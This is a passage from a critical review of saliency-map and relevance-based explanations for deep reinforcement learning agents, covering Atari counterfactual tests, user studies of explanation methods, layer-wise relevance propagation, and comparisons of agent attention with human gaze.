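As evidence of interpretability, Zhuang and colleagues report that AEGIS's attention had a correlation of 0.43 with human attention in the car-following task, compared with 0.24 without guidance. In a survey, 80 people ranked videos of three agents, and AEGIS had the best average rank for how understandable its attention and actions were. But the researchers had trained its attention to resemble human attention, so people would probably find it easier to understand even if that attention had little to do with the car's braking.

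They also use attention to explain why the unguided agent did badly in the new town. In training, its attention during a left turn fell on the pavement instead of the oncoming car, and its success rate dropped from 71% to 33% when the town changed. This fits their view that the agent had learned to rely on the pavement. But the new town also had different junctions, roads and traffic, any of which could have caused the drop. Changing only the pavement in the original town would test the explanation directly.

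## Changing the game to test what observers infer

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen found that researchers who explain agents with saliency maps rarely test their explanations with further experiments. They then ran three such tests on agents that play Atari games.

### Forty-six claims, three of them tested

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers that cited the original work on gradient maps, blur maps, object saliency or attention weights. In 11 of these papers, they found saliency maps used as evidence for 46 claims about agents. Every claim was based on the assumption that the highlighted area was what the agent was focusing on. Forty of the claims (87%) also included a proposed explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three of the 46 (7%) came with a further experiment.

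Annasamy and Sycara (2019) suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet beside it. The agent passed the pellet without eating it. They also inverted a triangular formation in Space Invaders, and the agent kept shooting from the left although this no longer worked. Rupprecht and colleagues (2018) suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned that it needed to surface for air. They let it play several games and found that it died mainly of suffocation.

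The percentages are shares of claims, not papers, and two papers supplied more than half of the claims, with 17 from *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* (2018) and eight from Greydanus and colleagues. Two of the 11 papers (18%) included a test. The list leaves out some relevant experiments, such as one that added fish to Seaquest to test Mott and colleagues' attention agent, but most explanations still went untested.

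Some claims are hard to test as worded. Zahavy and colleagues wrote that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues ask what observation could prove this wrong. A more specific claim, that the agent confuses the two, would be testable because replacing a diver with an enemy in the same place should then hardly change the network's outputs.

### Altering pixels and altering the game

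Atrey and colleagues describe an agent and its game with a causal diagram, which shows what influences what. The game's internal state includes the position of every object and the current score. A drawing procedure, F, turns this state into pixels. The agent's network turns the pixels into logits, which determine the action, and the action affects the next game state.

Saliency methods change the pixels after F has drawn the screen, so the altered screen may not match any game state. If an investigator instead moves the ball in the game state, F draws the new screen, and the result looks like an ordinary moment of play.

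The diagram leads to three kinds of change:

- A distortion changes the pixels but not the game state. Blurring is an example, and so is adding noise too faint for people to see.
- A semantics-preserving change alters the game state but keeps the concept under study. Mirroring a Breakout screen moves the tunnel through the bricks to the other side, but it is still a tunnel.
- A "fat-hand" change alters the game state and also disturbs the concept under study. Moving the player to a new position can do this, because it changes the player's relation to everything else on the screen.

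Claims about agents usually concern concepts such as tunnels and enemies, whereas most saliency maps come from distortions. Atrey and colleagues therefore test claims with semantics-preserving changes. They first write each claim in a fixed form:

{concept set X} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

For Breakout, X is the bricks, R is the ability to identify a partly finished tunnel, and B is moving the paddle to send the ball towards it. This form separates what the map shows (X) from what the observer adds (R and B).

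They ran the experiments in Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set any part of the game state. They trained one agent on Breakout and one on Amidar with A2C, a close relative of A3C, for 40 million steps each. Neither network had a memory, so an altered screen could not conflict with information stored from earlier screens. They made gradient, blur and object saliency maps of the same altered states and measured an object's saliency as the average over a rectangle around it.

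### Moving the Breakout tunnel

The first claim was that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, a popular reading of saliency maps like those of Greydanus and colleagues. If the tunnel itself makes the area salient, the saliency should follow the tunnel when it moves. Atrey and colleagues shifted the whole brick pattern sideways. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, so they repeated the test with the ball and paddle on the far left, and the saliency still did not follow the tunnel. The saliency pattern also changed when they mirrored the bricks, with or without the ball and paddle.

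The mirrored screen with all three objects is the most informative of these, because it keeps the distances between ball, paddle and tunnel. It shows that neither the tunnel nor its position relative to the ball and paddle is enough to produce the saliency, so location on the screen must also matter.

The test does not refute the claim that the agent aims at tunnels, because that claim is about behaviour B and the researchers measured only saliency. The agent might send the ball into the mirrored tunnel just as reliably, or it might aim well only at tunnels on the side where it usually digs them. To find out, researchers would have to let the agent play on from each altered state and record where the ball goes. The experiment also used a different agent from the one Greydanus and colleagues studied, so it casts doubt on their reasoning more than on their particular result.

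### A false score in Amidar

In Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man, the player has to travel along every passage on the board while avoiding enemies. The score on the screen was often as salient as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used it as a guide. Amidar is deterministic, so the agent could use the score to track how far along a familiar route it was.

Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways:

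- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it at one value between 0 and 200 for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and lowered it by 1 to 20 at every step.

They ran each version 50 times and compared the first 1,000 steps with normal play. All four changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because the agent died early. But the saliency of the score over time stayed close to what it was in normal play.

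They also measured whether steps with a larger difference in reward had a larger difference in saliency. For object saliency, the correlations ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, so differences in saliency accounted for at most 7.5% of the variation in reward differences. The correlations were between −0.10 and −0.02 for blur maps, and between 0.261 and 0.286 for gradient maps on the three game changes with published figures.

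In the paper's text, all but one of the object saliency correlations are described as statistically insignificant, but in its table only the correlation for the fixed score is insignificant (0.041, with a p-value of 0.20). This discrepancy matters little, because with 1,000 steps even a very weak correlation can be significant, and neighbouring steps are not independent. More seriously, the researchers set saliency to zero after the agent died and carried its last reward forward, so early deaths affect both quantities and could produce some correlation by themselves.

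This experiment shows that saliency can stay stable while behaviour changes. The score was about as salient when it misled the agent as when it was correct. Its saliency also did not depend on the score rising, since a fixed score was about as salient.

However, the drop in reward supports what the map showed in the first place. If the agent had ignored the score, changing it would have done no harm. A simple case shows why a faithful map can stay the same while behaviour changes. Suppose an agent goes left if the displayed score is above 10 and right if it is below 10, because

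Q_left − Q_right = score − 10

The gradient of this difference with respect to the score is 1, whatever the score is. If the true score is 12 and someone fixes the display at 5, the agent turns the wrong way, but the score's saliency is still 1. The map correctly shows how strongly the choice depends on the score, but observers can't infer from it whether the agent will choose well.

### Nearby and distant enemies

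Atrey and colleagues got the impression from the Amidar maps that enemies became more salient as they approached the player. This suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. They first checked this impression on 1,000 frames of one game, measuring distance as horizontal plus vertical separation. They then moved salient enemies closer to or farther from the player and measured the saliency again.

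The table gives the correlation between distance and saliency for each of the five enemies. A negative number means that closer enemies were more salient.

| Enemy | Object saliency, recorded game | Object saliency, enemy moved | Blur map, recorded game | Blur map, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
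| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

Object saliency shows no consistent pattern in the recorded game. The figure of −0.298 probably has a misplaced decimal point, because its published p-value of 0.35 would fit −0.030. Enemy 4 does tend to be more salient when it is closer, but enemy 3 shows the opposite. Moving the enemies made almost no difference.

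In the recorded game, closer enemies were more salient in the blur maps in all five cases, with p-values below 10⁻⁸, although the paper's text reports no correlation for these maps. When the researchers moved the enemies, the relationship disappeared for four of them and weakened for the fifth. An observer of these maps would have noticed a real pattern but been wrong about its cause. Something else that varied with distance during play, perhaps the enemy's place on the board, may have been responsible.

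Moving enemies provided only limited evidence. Judging from the published correlations and p-values, the researchers took only about 110 to 150 measurements for each of enemies 2 to 5, enough to detect a strong relationship but not a weak one. They also moved only enemies that were already salient. For gradient maps, the slopes, correlations and p-values are all exactly zero, which looks more like a failed calculation than a measurement.

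The result is evidence against the claim that an enemy's distance determines its saliency. It does not show that the agent fails to avoid nearby enemies, because the researchers did not compare saliency with collisions. Distance is also an imperfect measure of danger in Amidar, since an enemy two steps away on another passage may be less of a threat than one farther away on the same passage.

### Should a learned concept always look the same?

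All three tests assume that a concept the network has learned should produce similar saliency wherever it appears. Atrey and colleagues argue that the learned representation is fixed after training, so its relationship to saliency should stay the same when the screen changes. But saliency measures how much an object affects the output in a particular state, which can vary even when the representation does not.

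For example, the toy agent's response to the ball levels off, so a gradient map would highlight the ball when x₁ is 0.5 but not when x₁ is 2, even though the same part of the network responds to the ball in both states.

An object's importance can also depend on the situation. If the bricks move but the ball does not, the ball may be unable to reach the tunnel on its next bounce, and even a network that has fully learned to use tunnels might then give it less weight. Mirroring the whole scene avoids this problem because it preserves the situation. But nothing in training requires the network to treat left and right alike. Convolutional filters detect the same pattern anywhere on the screen, whereas the fully connected layers after them have separate weights for each position. If tunnels appeared on only one side during training, the network could have learned to use them only there.

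In that case, the map would have shown a real limit of the agent. Atrey and colleagues similarly write that the tunnel hypothesis "does not hold for all possible tunnels". Whether such an agent has learned the concept of a tunnel depends on how broadly the concept is defined, and an experiment on the agent's behaviour would be more useful than settling the definition.

Changing the game state also doesn't fully solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Amidar can display a score that starts at 3,000 and falls at every step, but this never happens in normal play. The agent may have died early because it relied on the score or because the screen was unfamiliar, and comparing several kinds of change only partly separates these explanations.

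Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploration but cannot explain behaviour without other evidence. They tested only three hypotheses about two agents, which is little evidence for such a general rule. Their argument is stronger, because a map shows how outputs respond to pixels, and several strategies can produce the same responses. None of the tests shows that the maps measured those responses incorrectly. Hilton and colleagues' edits to the CoinRun agent show that experiments can also support an interpretation, and Beylier and colleagues have since developed more systematic ways to use the maps.

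### Maps and reward bars in a strategy game

Maps might still help people understand an agent, though the evidence from earlier user studies was mixed. Maps helped some students notice an agent that cheated with hint pixels, but Iyer and colleagues found object saliency no better than screenshots for predicting a Ms. Pac-Man agent's moves.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken an AI course. They built a simple strategy game in which the agent must attack one of four objects at each decision point. The agent gains points for damaging enemies and loses points for damage to itself or its allies.

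They compared saliency maps with reward decomposition, which divides a Q-value into parts for different types of reward:

Q(s, a) = Σ꜀ Q꜀(s, a)

The agent had six reward types, such as damage to an enemy fort, and a separate network for each. Participants saw the reward types as bars, which showed whether the agent preferred an attack for the damage it would do or for the allies it would spare. The saliency maps showed how each bar changed when the researchers altered a property of an object, such as by turning a friend into an enemy or changing an object's health by 30%. With four targets, six reward types and five properties, one decision could have up to 120 maps.

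Each participant saw the maps, the bars, both or neither. At 14 decision points they predicted the agent's target, then saw what the agent did and any explanation their group received. At the end they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, seeing the bars had a significant effect (p = 0.012), but the effect of seeing the maps was weaker and could be due to chance (p = 0.086). The bars also helped people notice that the agent predicted penalties for harming allies even when it attacked enemies. All eight participants who noticed this flaw had seen the bars.

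Anderson and colleagues credit the maps with a different benefit, helping participants notice that the agent changed its behaviour when it was about to die, but this result could be due to chance. Ten of the 15 participants who noticed the change had seen maps. About half of all participants saw maps, so if maps made no difference, ten or more of the 15 would have seen them about 15% of the time.

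None of the explanations consistently improved people's predictions, and people did not get better over the 14 decisions. At three decision points, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. People with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten times in the other three groups combined. One person with both tried to combine the agent's own health, the friend-or-enemy status and the enemies' health and predicted the wrong target, while someone without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the weakest enemy.

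But the maps may have helped with some decisions. At one point the agent chose neither the strongest nor the weakest enemy, and everyone who had seen only the bars answered incorrectly. A participant who had seen both explanations answered correctly after reasoning about the attention to health shown in the maps. The tutorial had described the maps as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", which encourages participants to interpret saliency as the agent's focus. The same interpretation appears in all 46 surveyed claims.

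### Which moments people see

Any study of saliency maps must choose which states to show, and this choice can matter more than the maps. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) separated the effects of the two with 133 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

Researchers trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One received the normal game score, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one lost an extra 100 points whenever a ghost caught it. Participants watched a short video summary of each agent, which showed five moments of play with the ten steps before and after each.

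Half of the participants saw randomly chosen moments. The others saw moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, an algorithm that looks for states in which the choice of action matters. It scores a state by

I(s) = (highest Q-value) − (second-highest Q-value)

and leaves out states that resemble ones already in the summary. In each half, some participants also saw saliency maps, which the researchers made with a version of LRP and laid over the video in green.

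Participants chose up to three objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy and described the strategy in words. They then saw the agents in pairs and picked the one from each pair that they would want to play for them, with a bonus for choosing the better player. The table gives average results.

| Task | Random moments | Random, with maps | Selected moments | Selected, with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
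| Choosing important objects (score) | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| Choosing the better agent | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |

Selecting the moments helped people choose objects better, whether or not they saw maps. Adding maps did not significantly improve performance on either task. With random moments, the maps seem to have made people worse at choosing objects. The researchers tested only for improvement and got a p-value of 0.965, so a test for harm would have given about 0.035.

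Two of the nine comparisons between people with and without maps were mildly encouraging. Maps raised the share of correct agent choices for random moments from 54% to 65% (p = 0.062) and the score for written descriptions of selected moments from 1.50 to 2.13 (p = 0.088). But these were the best two results, and about one of nine p-values would fall below 0.1 by chance.

The improvement in the descriptions may also be partly circular. It came mainly from people who wrote that the agent paid attention to the area around Pac-Man, which the researchers had decided in advance was correct. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the agents' actual reasoning. If the answers they scored as correct matched what the maps showed, participants could earn points by describing the maps, whether or not the maps were faithful. In the weight-randomisation test, these maps had depended too little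 on the fully connected layers and had not distinguished well between actions.

Most participants did not mention the maps when they justified their answers. Some found the green areas hard to follow in a moving video. In pilot studies, some participants thought an agent was good because its attention was spread widely, when it had not learned what was important. The 19 participants with AI training seemed to benefit more from the maps when comparing agents, but each group had only four or five of them, so this result is only suggestive.

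Showing people how a decision would change may work better. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) gave users altered screens on which the agent would choose a different action. These users earned 50% of the maximum score on a task about understanding agents, compared with 37% in Huber and colleagues' study. The two groups came from separate studies, so the explanations may not account for the whole difference. Users also found the altered screens less satisfying than saliency maps.

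### Guessing what an agent wants

In a more recent experiment, *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards: for eating dots, for eating energy pills and ghosts, for surviving, or for losing a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people a screen with an explanation of an agent's decision and asked which of the four goals the agent had. The agent's training reward determined the correct answer, so it did not depend on anyone's reading of the maps. Each person answered four questions for each kind of explanation.

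| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| The agent's next action, in words | 28.7% |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% |

Guessing would give 25% accuracy. With 400 answers for each explanation, 22.5% is indistinguishable from guessing, but the wrong answers were not random. For every goal, the most common answer from people who saw SARFA maps was wrong. When the agent was trying to lose a life, people answered 37 times out of 100 that it was trying to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that people assumed the agent would find the same features important for a goal as they would.

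The task was difficult for SARFA, which is designed to explain the next action rather than show a goal. The expected rewards helped mainly with one agent, because only the agent trying to lose a life expected negative rewards. SARFA's maps had helped people find the correct move in the chess study, but those maps explained the same move people were looking for.

Participants were often too confident in their answers. Their ratings of how well they understood an explanation, and how easy it made the task, did not correlate with how often they were right.

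## Tracing relevance through the weights during training

Participants in the user studies had to interpret saliency maps one screen at a time. Researchers can instead add up the saliency on each object over many screens and compare the totals across copies of a network saved during training. Each copy has fixed weights, so the maps are still post-hoc explanations, but comparing copies can show when the network began to respond to the ball or the bricks. Two studies of this kind use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which needs one forward pass and one modified backward pass per map.

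### How LRP divides an output

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed dividing an image classifier's output among the pixels. LRP treats the output, such as a Q-value, as an amount of relevance. Working backwards, each neuron j shares its relevance Rⱼ among the neurons that feed into it. If qᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, neuron i receives

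Rᵢ = Σⱼ (qᵢⱼ / Σₖ qₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

The simplest choice for qᵢⱼ is the activation of neuron i times the weight of its connection to j. The fractions for each neuron j add up to 1, so every layer has the same total relevance, and the pixel scores add up to the Q-value. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) describes LRP as a modified chain rule, because LRP multiplies by terms like these fractions where ordinary backpropagation multiplies by partial derivatives.

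A network with two hidden neurons shows how this works. Suppose the inputs are ball = 2 and brick = 1, and

h₁ = ReLU(ball + 2·brick) = 4

h₂ = ReLU(2·ball − brick) = 3

Q = h₁ + 2·h₂ = 10

Neuron h₁ contributes 4 to Q and h₂ contributes 6, so their relevances are 4 and 6. The ball and the brick each contribute 2 to h₁, so each gets half of its relevance, or 2. The ball contributes 4 to h₂ and the brick contributes −1, for a total of 3. The ball therefore gets 4/3 of h₂'s relevance, or 8, and the brick gets −1/3 of it, or −2.

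Both Atari studies use a different rule in most layers, α1β0, which ignores negative contributions. The ball then gets all 6 from h₂.

| Rule | Ball | Brick | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contributions | 2 + 8 = 10 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 10 |
| Positive contributions only (α1β0) | 2 + 6 = 8 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 10 |

Both rules conserve the total relevance, so conservation is no basis for choosing between the maps. Setting the brick to 0 leaves Q at 10, because h₁ falls by 2 while h₂, which has twice the weight in Q, rises by 1. The α1β0 rule therefore gives a fifth of the relevance to an input whose removal does not change Q. The rule counts the brick's positive contribution to h₁ but ignores its negative contribution to h₂.

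In deep networks, ignoring negative contributions can also make the maps for different actions look alike. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) shows that the combined backward calculation under α1β0 converges to a rank-1 matrix as the number of layers grows, and multiplying by such a matrix always gives the same pattern, only stronger or weaker. The Atari networks have only five layers, which should limit the problem, though the LRP maps in the Ms. Pac-Man user study distinguished poorly between actions. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a single theory for why maps from rules like α1β0 look clean but change little when the weights are randomised. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) is a further critique of the weight-randomisation test.

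### Two hundred copies of a Breakout agent

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used LRP to follow DQN agents as they learned Breakout. They trained each agent for 200 epochs of 100,000 updates and saved a copy after every epoch. A fully trained agent then played 2,000 frames, and the researchers gave all 200 copies the same frames from early and late in this game. They repeated the training six times.

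For each object they calculated

r = (relevance on the object / relevance on the whole frame) × (area of the frame / area of the object)

An object that covers 1% of the frame and gets 10% of the relevance has an r of 10. Relevance concentrated on the ball before the agents could play even moderately well, and on the paddle a few epochs later. After about 40 epochs, relevance began to rise in the tunnel area, which the researchers defined as the cleared parts of the leftmost and rightmost columns of bricks. It levelled off there around epoch 80.

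The network's design and training affected this sequence. With two convolutional layers instead of three, relevance reached the ball and paddle about five epochs later. With one fully connected layer instead of two, it reached them early but never shifted to the tunnel, and the agent returned only about three balls in four. The replay memory stores past moments of play for the agent to train on again. A larger memory delayed the shift to the tunnel but made it more abrupt and put more relevance there.

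Lapuschkin and colleagues interpret the shift as the agent discovering a tunnel-building strategy. Their gradient maps of the same networks showed no response to the tunnel, so the interpretation remains uncertain.

LRP's treatment of black pixels adds to the doubt. A black pixel has the value 0 and would get no relevance under α1β0, so in the first layer the researchers divided relevance in proportion to the squared weights, regardless of pixel values. Each filter in that layer covers 8 by 8 pixels, but a cleared column is about four pixels wide, so a filter that responds to the bricks beside the column will also put relevance on the column itself. Altering the bricks during play would have tested the strategy more directly.

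The maps were easier to check in Video Pinball. Relevance disappeared from the flippers, and the agent indeed never used them when it played. It scored by nudging the table just gently enough to avoid a penalty.

### The attention profile

Beylier and colleagues extended this approach to more games and algorithms and added tests of behaviour. In a workshop paper, Beylier (2024), in *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, had already reported that attention developed in phases that were consistent across variations of a game. The later study summarises many maps in an attention profile, which gives each named object a share of the relevance:

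1. Run the network on an input and trace relevance from the output back to the last hidden layer, which has 512 neurons in the Atari agents.
2. Keep the smallest set of neurons that holds at least 90% of the relevance.
3. Give each of these neurons a relevance of 1 and trace it back to the pixels.
4. Add up the pixel scores within each object, multiply by the neuron's relevance from step 1, and add up the results for all the neurons.
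5. Average over 50 inputs.

In symbols, the score of an object o is

h(o) = (1/50) · Σₓ Σₖ Rₖ(x) · Σₚ Rₚ⁽ᵏ⁾(x)

where x runs over the inputs, k over the selected neurons and p over the object's pixels. LRP is linear in the relevance it starts with, so this gives almost the same result as tracing the output straight back to the pixels. The only difference is the relevance of the neurons left out in step 2.

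Beylier and colleagues gave the same 50 inputs to every copy of an agent, so any change in the profile must come from the weights. They drew the inputs from the games of ten untrained and ten trained A2C agents and kept only screens that showed every object without overlap. Agents trained with other algorithms may rarely see such screens. For Breakout, the researchers repeated the analysis with new inputs at each stage of training. The shares of DQN and a variant, QR-DQN, differed at some stages, but their final profiles were similar.

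The profile adds up relevance without dividing by area, so larger objects tend to receive larger shares. When the researchers doubled the size of the ball in a version of Pong, the ball's share of relevance was already much larger before training began. Comparisons between agents on the same inputs are therefore more reliable than comparisons between objects.

Software located the objects' pixels using the game's memory, colours or simulator, but the researchers chose which objects to include. A profile can't show that the agent relies on something the researchers left out, or on a relation such as the distance between the ball and the paddle.

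### Recolouring the bricks

Beylier and colleagues compared ten Breakout agents for each of A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN. A2C and PPO learn from recent play, while DQN and QR-DQN also reuse older play from a replay buffer. QR-DQN predicts the distribution of future rewards for each action instead of a single Q-value. With all four algorithms, relevance moved from the bricks and the displayed score to the ball and paddle before the game score improved noticeably. Later, the bricks regained a large share of the relevance in DQN and QR-DQN but not in A2C and PPO.

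The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks and measured

Δr = (reward with new colours − normal reward) / normal reward

A value of −1 means that the agent lost its entire reward. The table gives approximate results.

| Algorithm | Final score | Bricks' share of relevance | Δr with recoloured bricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 400 | 20% | 0 |
| PPO | 400 | 20% | 0 |
| DQN | 200 | 60% | close to −1 |
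| QR-DQN | 400 | 60% | close to −1 |

QR-DQN scored about as well as A2C and PPO, so its score alone would not have revealed the weakness. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks changed a similar number of pixels but had no measurable effect on any of the algorithms. This makes it less likely that DQN and QR-DQN fail whenever many pixels change.

The drop in reward shows that the bricks' appearance affects how DQN and QR-DQN play. The profiles alone would be weaker evidence, because maps of predicted reward can highlight bricks that don't affect the choice of action. A further test could recolour the ball or paddle, which should lower the reward of A2C and PPO if the profiles predict weaknesses in general.

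Beylier and colleagues suspected the replay buffer, since it lets an agent train repeatedly on rare arrangements of bricks. They trained DQN and QR-DQN agents with buffers holding 100 to 1,000,000 moments of play. The bricks received about 25% of the relevance with small buffers and about 60% with large ones, and DQN agents with small buffers coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and each average covers only three agents. Still, this is stronger evidence about the cause than the comparison of algorithms, because the researchers changed only the buffer. The result also fits Lapuschkin and colleagues' finding that a larger memory put more relevance on the tunnel area.

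### What a p-value of 0.01 means here

The profiles also differed between algorithms in Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. To test this, Beylier and colleagues measured the distance between each pair of agents' profiles and calculated a statistic called R. R is 1 if every pair of agents trained with the same algorithm is more alike than any pair trained with different ones, and around 0 if the algorithm makes no difference. With 40 agents per game, R was 0.80 in Pong, 0.88 in Space Invaders, 0.90 in Breakout and 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man.

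The p-value was 0.01 in every game. The researchers calculated it by shuffling the algorithm labels 99 times and counting how often R was at least as large as with the real labels. The real arrangement is included in the count, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/100. Some captions give p < 0.01, which is impossible with 99 shuffles. Because every game reached the minimum, the p-values don't show which games had the clearest differences, but such high values of R are unlikely to be due to chance.

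The cause of the differences is less certain. Beylier and colleagues define an algorithm as the learning rule and its settings, and these settings varied. For example, PPO used a discount factor of 0.98 in the Atari games, while the others used 0.99. The study covers only four algorithms, and the researchers ran the recolouring test in only one game.

### Two balls with different rewards

To isolate the effect of rewards, Beylier and colleagues built three versions of Pong and trained A2C agents on each. The baseline version has one ball, B1, and the agent receives +1 when it scores a point and −1 when it misses. The distractor version adds a second ball, B2, which carries no reward. In the dual version, the agent receives +1 each time it hits B2 and −1 when it misses it.

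In all three versions, relevance moved from the displayed scores to the balls, then to the opponent's paddle and finally to the agent's own paddle. The last shift coincided with better play. At the end of training, B1 had a larger share of the relevance than B2 in the distractor version and a smaller share in the dual version. With 50 agents per version, the relevance profiles of these two versions were almost completely separate (R = 0.97, p = 0.01).

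The researchers then tested 20 agents from each version in 100 trials where an agent could reach either ball but not both. Agents most often went for the ball with the larger share of relevance. The published results show these rates only in a chart, without exact figures.

This agreement between maps and behaviour is weaker evidence than it seems because the rewards could explain both. In the dual version, B2 gives a reward for every hit, while B1 gives one only when it gets past an opponent that follows it. We could predict from these rules alone that agents would prefer B2. A better test would check whether, among agents trained on the same version, those with more relevance on B2 also choose it more often.

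In the distractor version, some relevance still falls on the second ball, B2, and agents sometimes hit it, which the researchers describe as an unintended strategy. But a network has to detect B2 to avoid confusing it with the first ball, so relevance on B2 does not show that the agent has learned to aim for it.

The paper also claims that swapping the balls' colours did not change the agents' preferences, but its appendix describes a different result. The researchers trained 20 new agents per version with the colours swapped and found that the profiles followed the balls' roles rather than their colours. They do not report these agents' choices.

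### Buttons that move

In the third case study, PPO agents control a simulated human arm with 26 muscles and 5 joints. The agents receive camera images and proprioception, which is information about the arm itself, such as its joint angles. In one task, a display shows a colour and the agent has four seconds to press whichever of four buttons matches it. In the other, the agent uses a joystick to park a remote-controlled car.

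Vision had the larger share of relevance in the parking task, while proprioception had the larger share in the button task. Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agents had memorised the buttons' positions, which never changed, so they trained other agents with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 cm. After 50 million steps, the buttons had a significantly larger share of relevance in these agents than in the original ones (p = 0.009, a difference of 1.31 standard deviations).

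For the curves that follow relevance during training, the number of agents is unclear because the text gives three per task and the caption gives ten. The comparison of fixed and moving buttons used ten agents of each kind, which matches the published statistics. The paper calls its test a paired t-test, but its reported statistics fit an unpaired one. With ten agents per group and a difference of 1.31 standard deviations, an unpaired test gives t ≈ 2.93 and p ≈ 0.009, whereas a paired test would give p ≈ 0.003. An unpaired test is the right choice because the two groups consist of separate agents.

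More seriously, the agents with moving buttons hardly learned the task. Their average score was −4.5, compared with 76.4 for the others, so the extra relevance on the buttons could be typical of agents that are still failing. The experiment also doesn't show what the original agents do when a button moves. If they rely on memory, they should press the place where the button used to be. Moving the buttons after training would test this without training new agents.

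### Repeating the analysis with other maps

Beylier and colleagues repeated many of their analyses with gradients, SmoothGrad and the blur method. All three methods showed that DQN and QR-DQN relied heavily on the bricks and that the preferred ball depended on the rewards. SmoothGrad also gave the bricks a larger share of saliency in A2C and PPO, possibly because its averaging spreads saliency from the ball and score into the bricks. The researchers repeated the analysis of the moving buttons only with gradients. The average difference was in the same direction as before, but the test was inconclusive.

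The agreement makes it unlikely that the brick result is peculiar to LRP. But the researchers applied these three methods to the last hidden layer instead of the output, so their maps show what disturbs the hidden neurons rather than what affects the agent's choice.

Critics complain that researchers rarely test such readings, but the brick study is a clear improvement. Its researchers used a difference between maps to predict a weakness, found that weakness in the agents' play and changed a likely cause. The two-ball and moving-button studies also include experiments, but rewards and poor learning could also explain their results.

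### Human gaze as a reference

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, also followed saliency during training, but compared it with where expert players look. They trained a network on eye-tracking data to predict gaze, then made blur maps of PPO agents on 100 fixed screens from each of six Atari games. The correlation between the maps and predicted gaze rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 afterwards. Maps from agents trained with different random seeds had an average correlation of 0.924 with each other, which supports Beylier and colleagues' finding that agents trained in the same way have similar profiles.

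The untrained networks' correlation with gaze was already more than half its final value. Guo and colleagues attribute this to visually prominent objects, which affect a random network and which people also tend to look at.

The paper also reports that the maps' similarity to human gaze rose and fell with the game score, with an average correlation of 0.813 over the saved copies. But each game had only ten copies, and two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if neither affects the other. The paper describes the correlations for all games as significant, although its appendix gives p-values of 0.054 and 0.056 for two games on a second measure of similarity. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps became more like human gaze even though the agents never learned to score.

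The discount factor also affected the maps, which were closest to human gaze with a factor of 0.9. With 0.9999, the Breakout agents' maps highlighted the number of remaining lives instead of the ball. This is one reason why the learning rule alone may not explain the differences between Beylier and colleagues' PPO agents and the others.

Guo and colleagues classified mistakes by comparing an agent's saliency map with human gaze just before the agent lost a life. They suspected that the agent had missed an important object if the two differed, and that it had detected the object but chosen the wrong action if they matched. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps were less like human gaze before a lost life than in normal play, while in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest they were more like it. The closer match in those two games may simply reflect danger, since a nearby enemy attracts a player's gaze and strongly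 affects the agent's output.

Gaze also doesn't record everything people use, because players remember objects without looking at them. An agent can play well by relying on things that people ignore, so a mismatch with gaze isn't necessarily a fault. Guo and colleagues recommend using such mismatches to form hypotheses and then altering the game to test them, as Beylier and colleagues did with the bricks.
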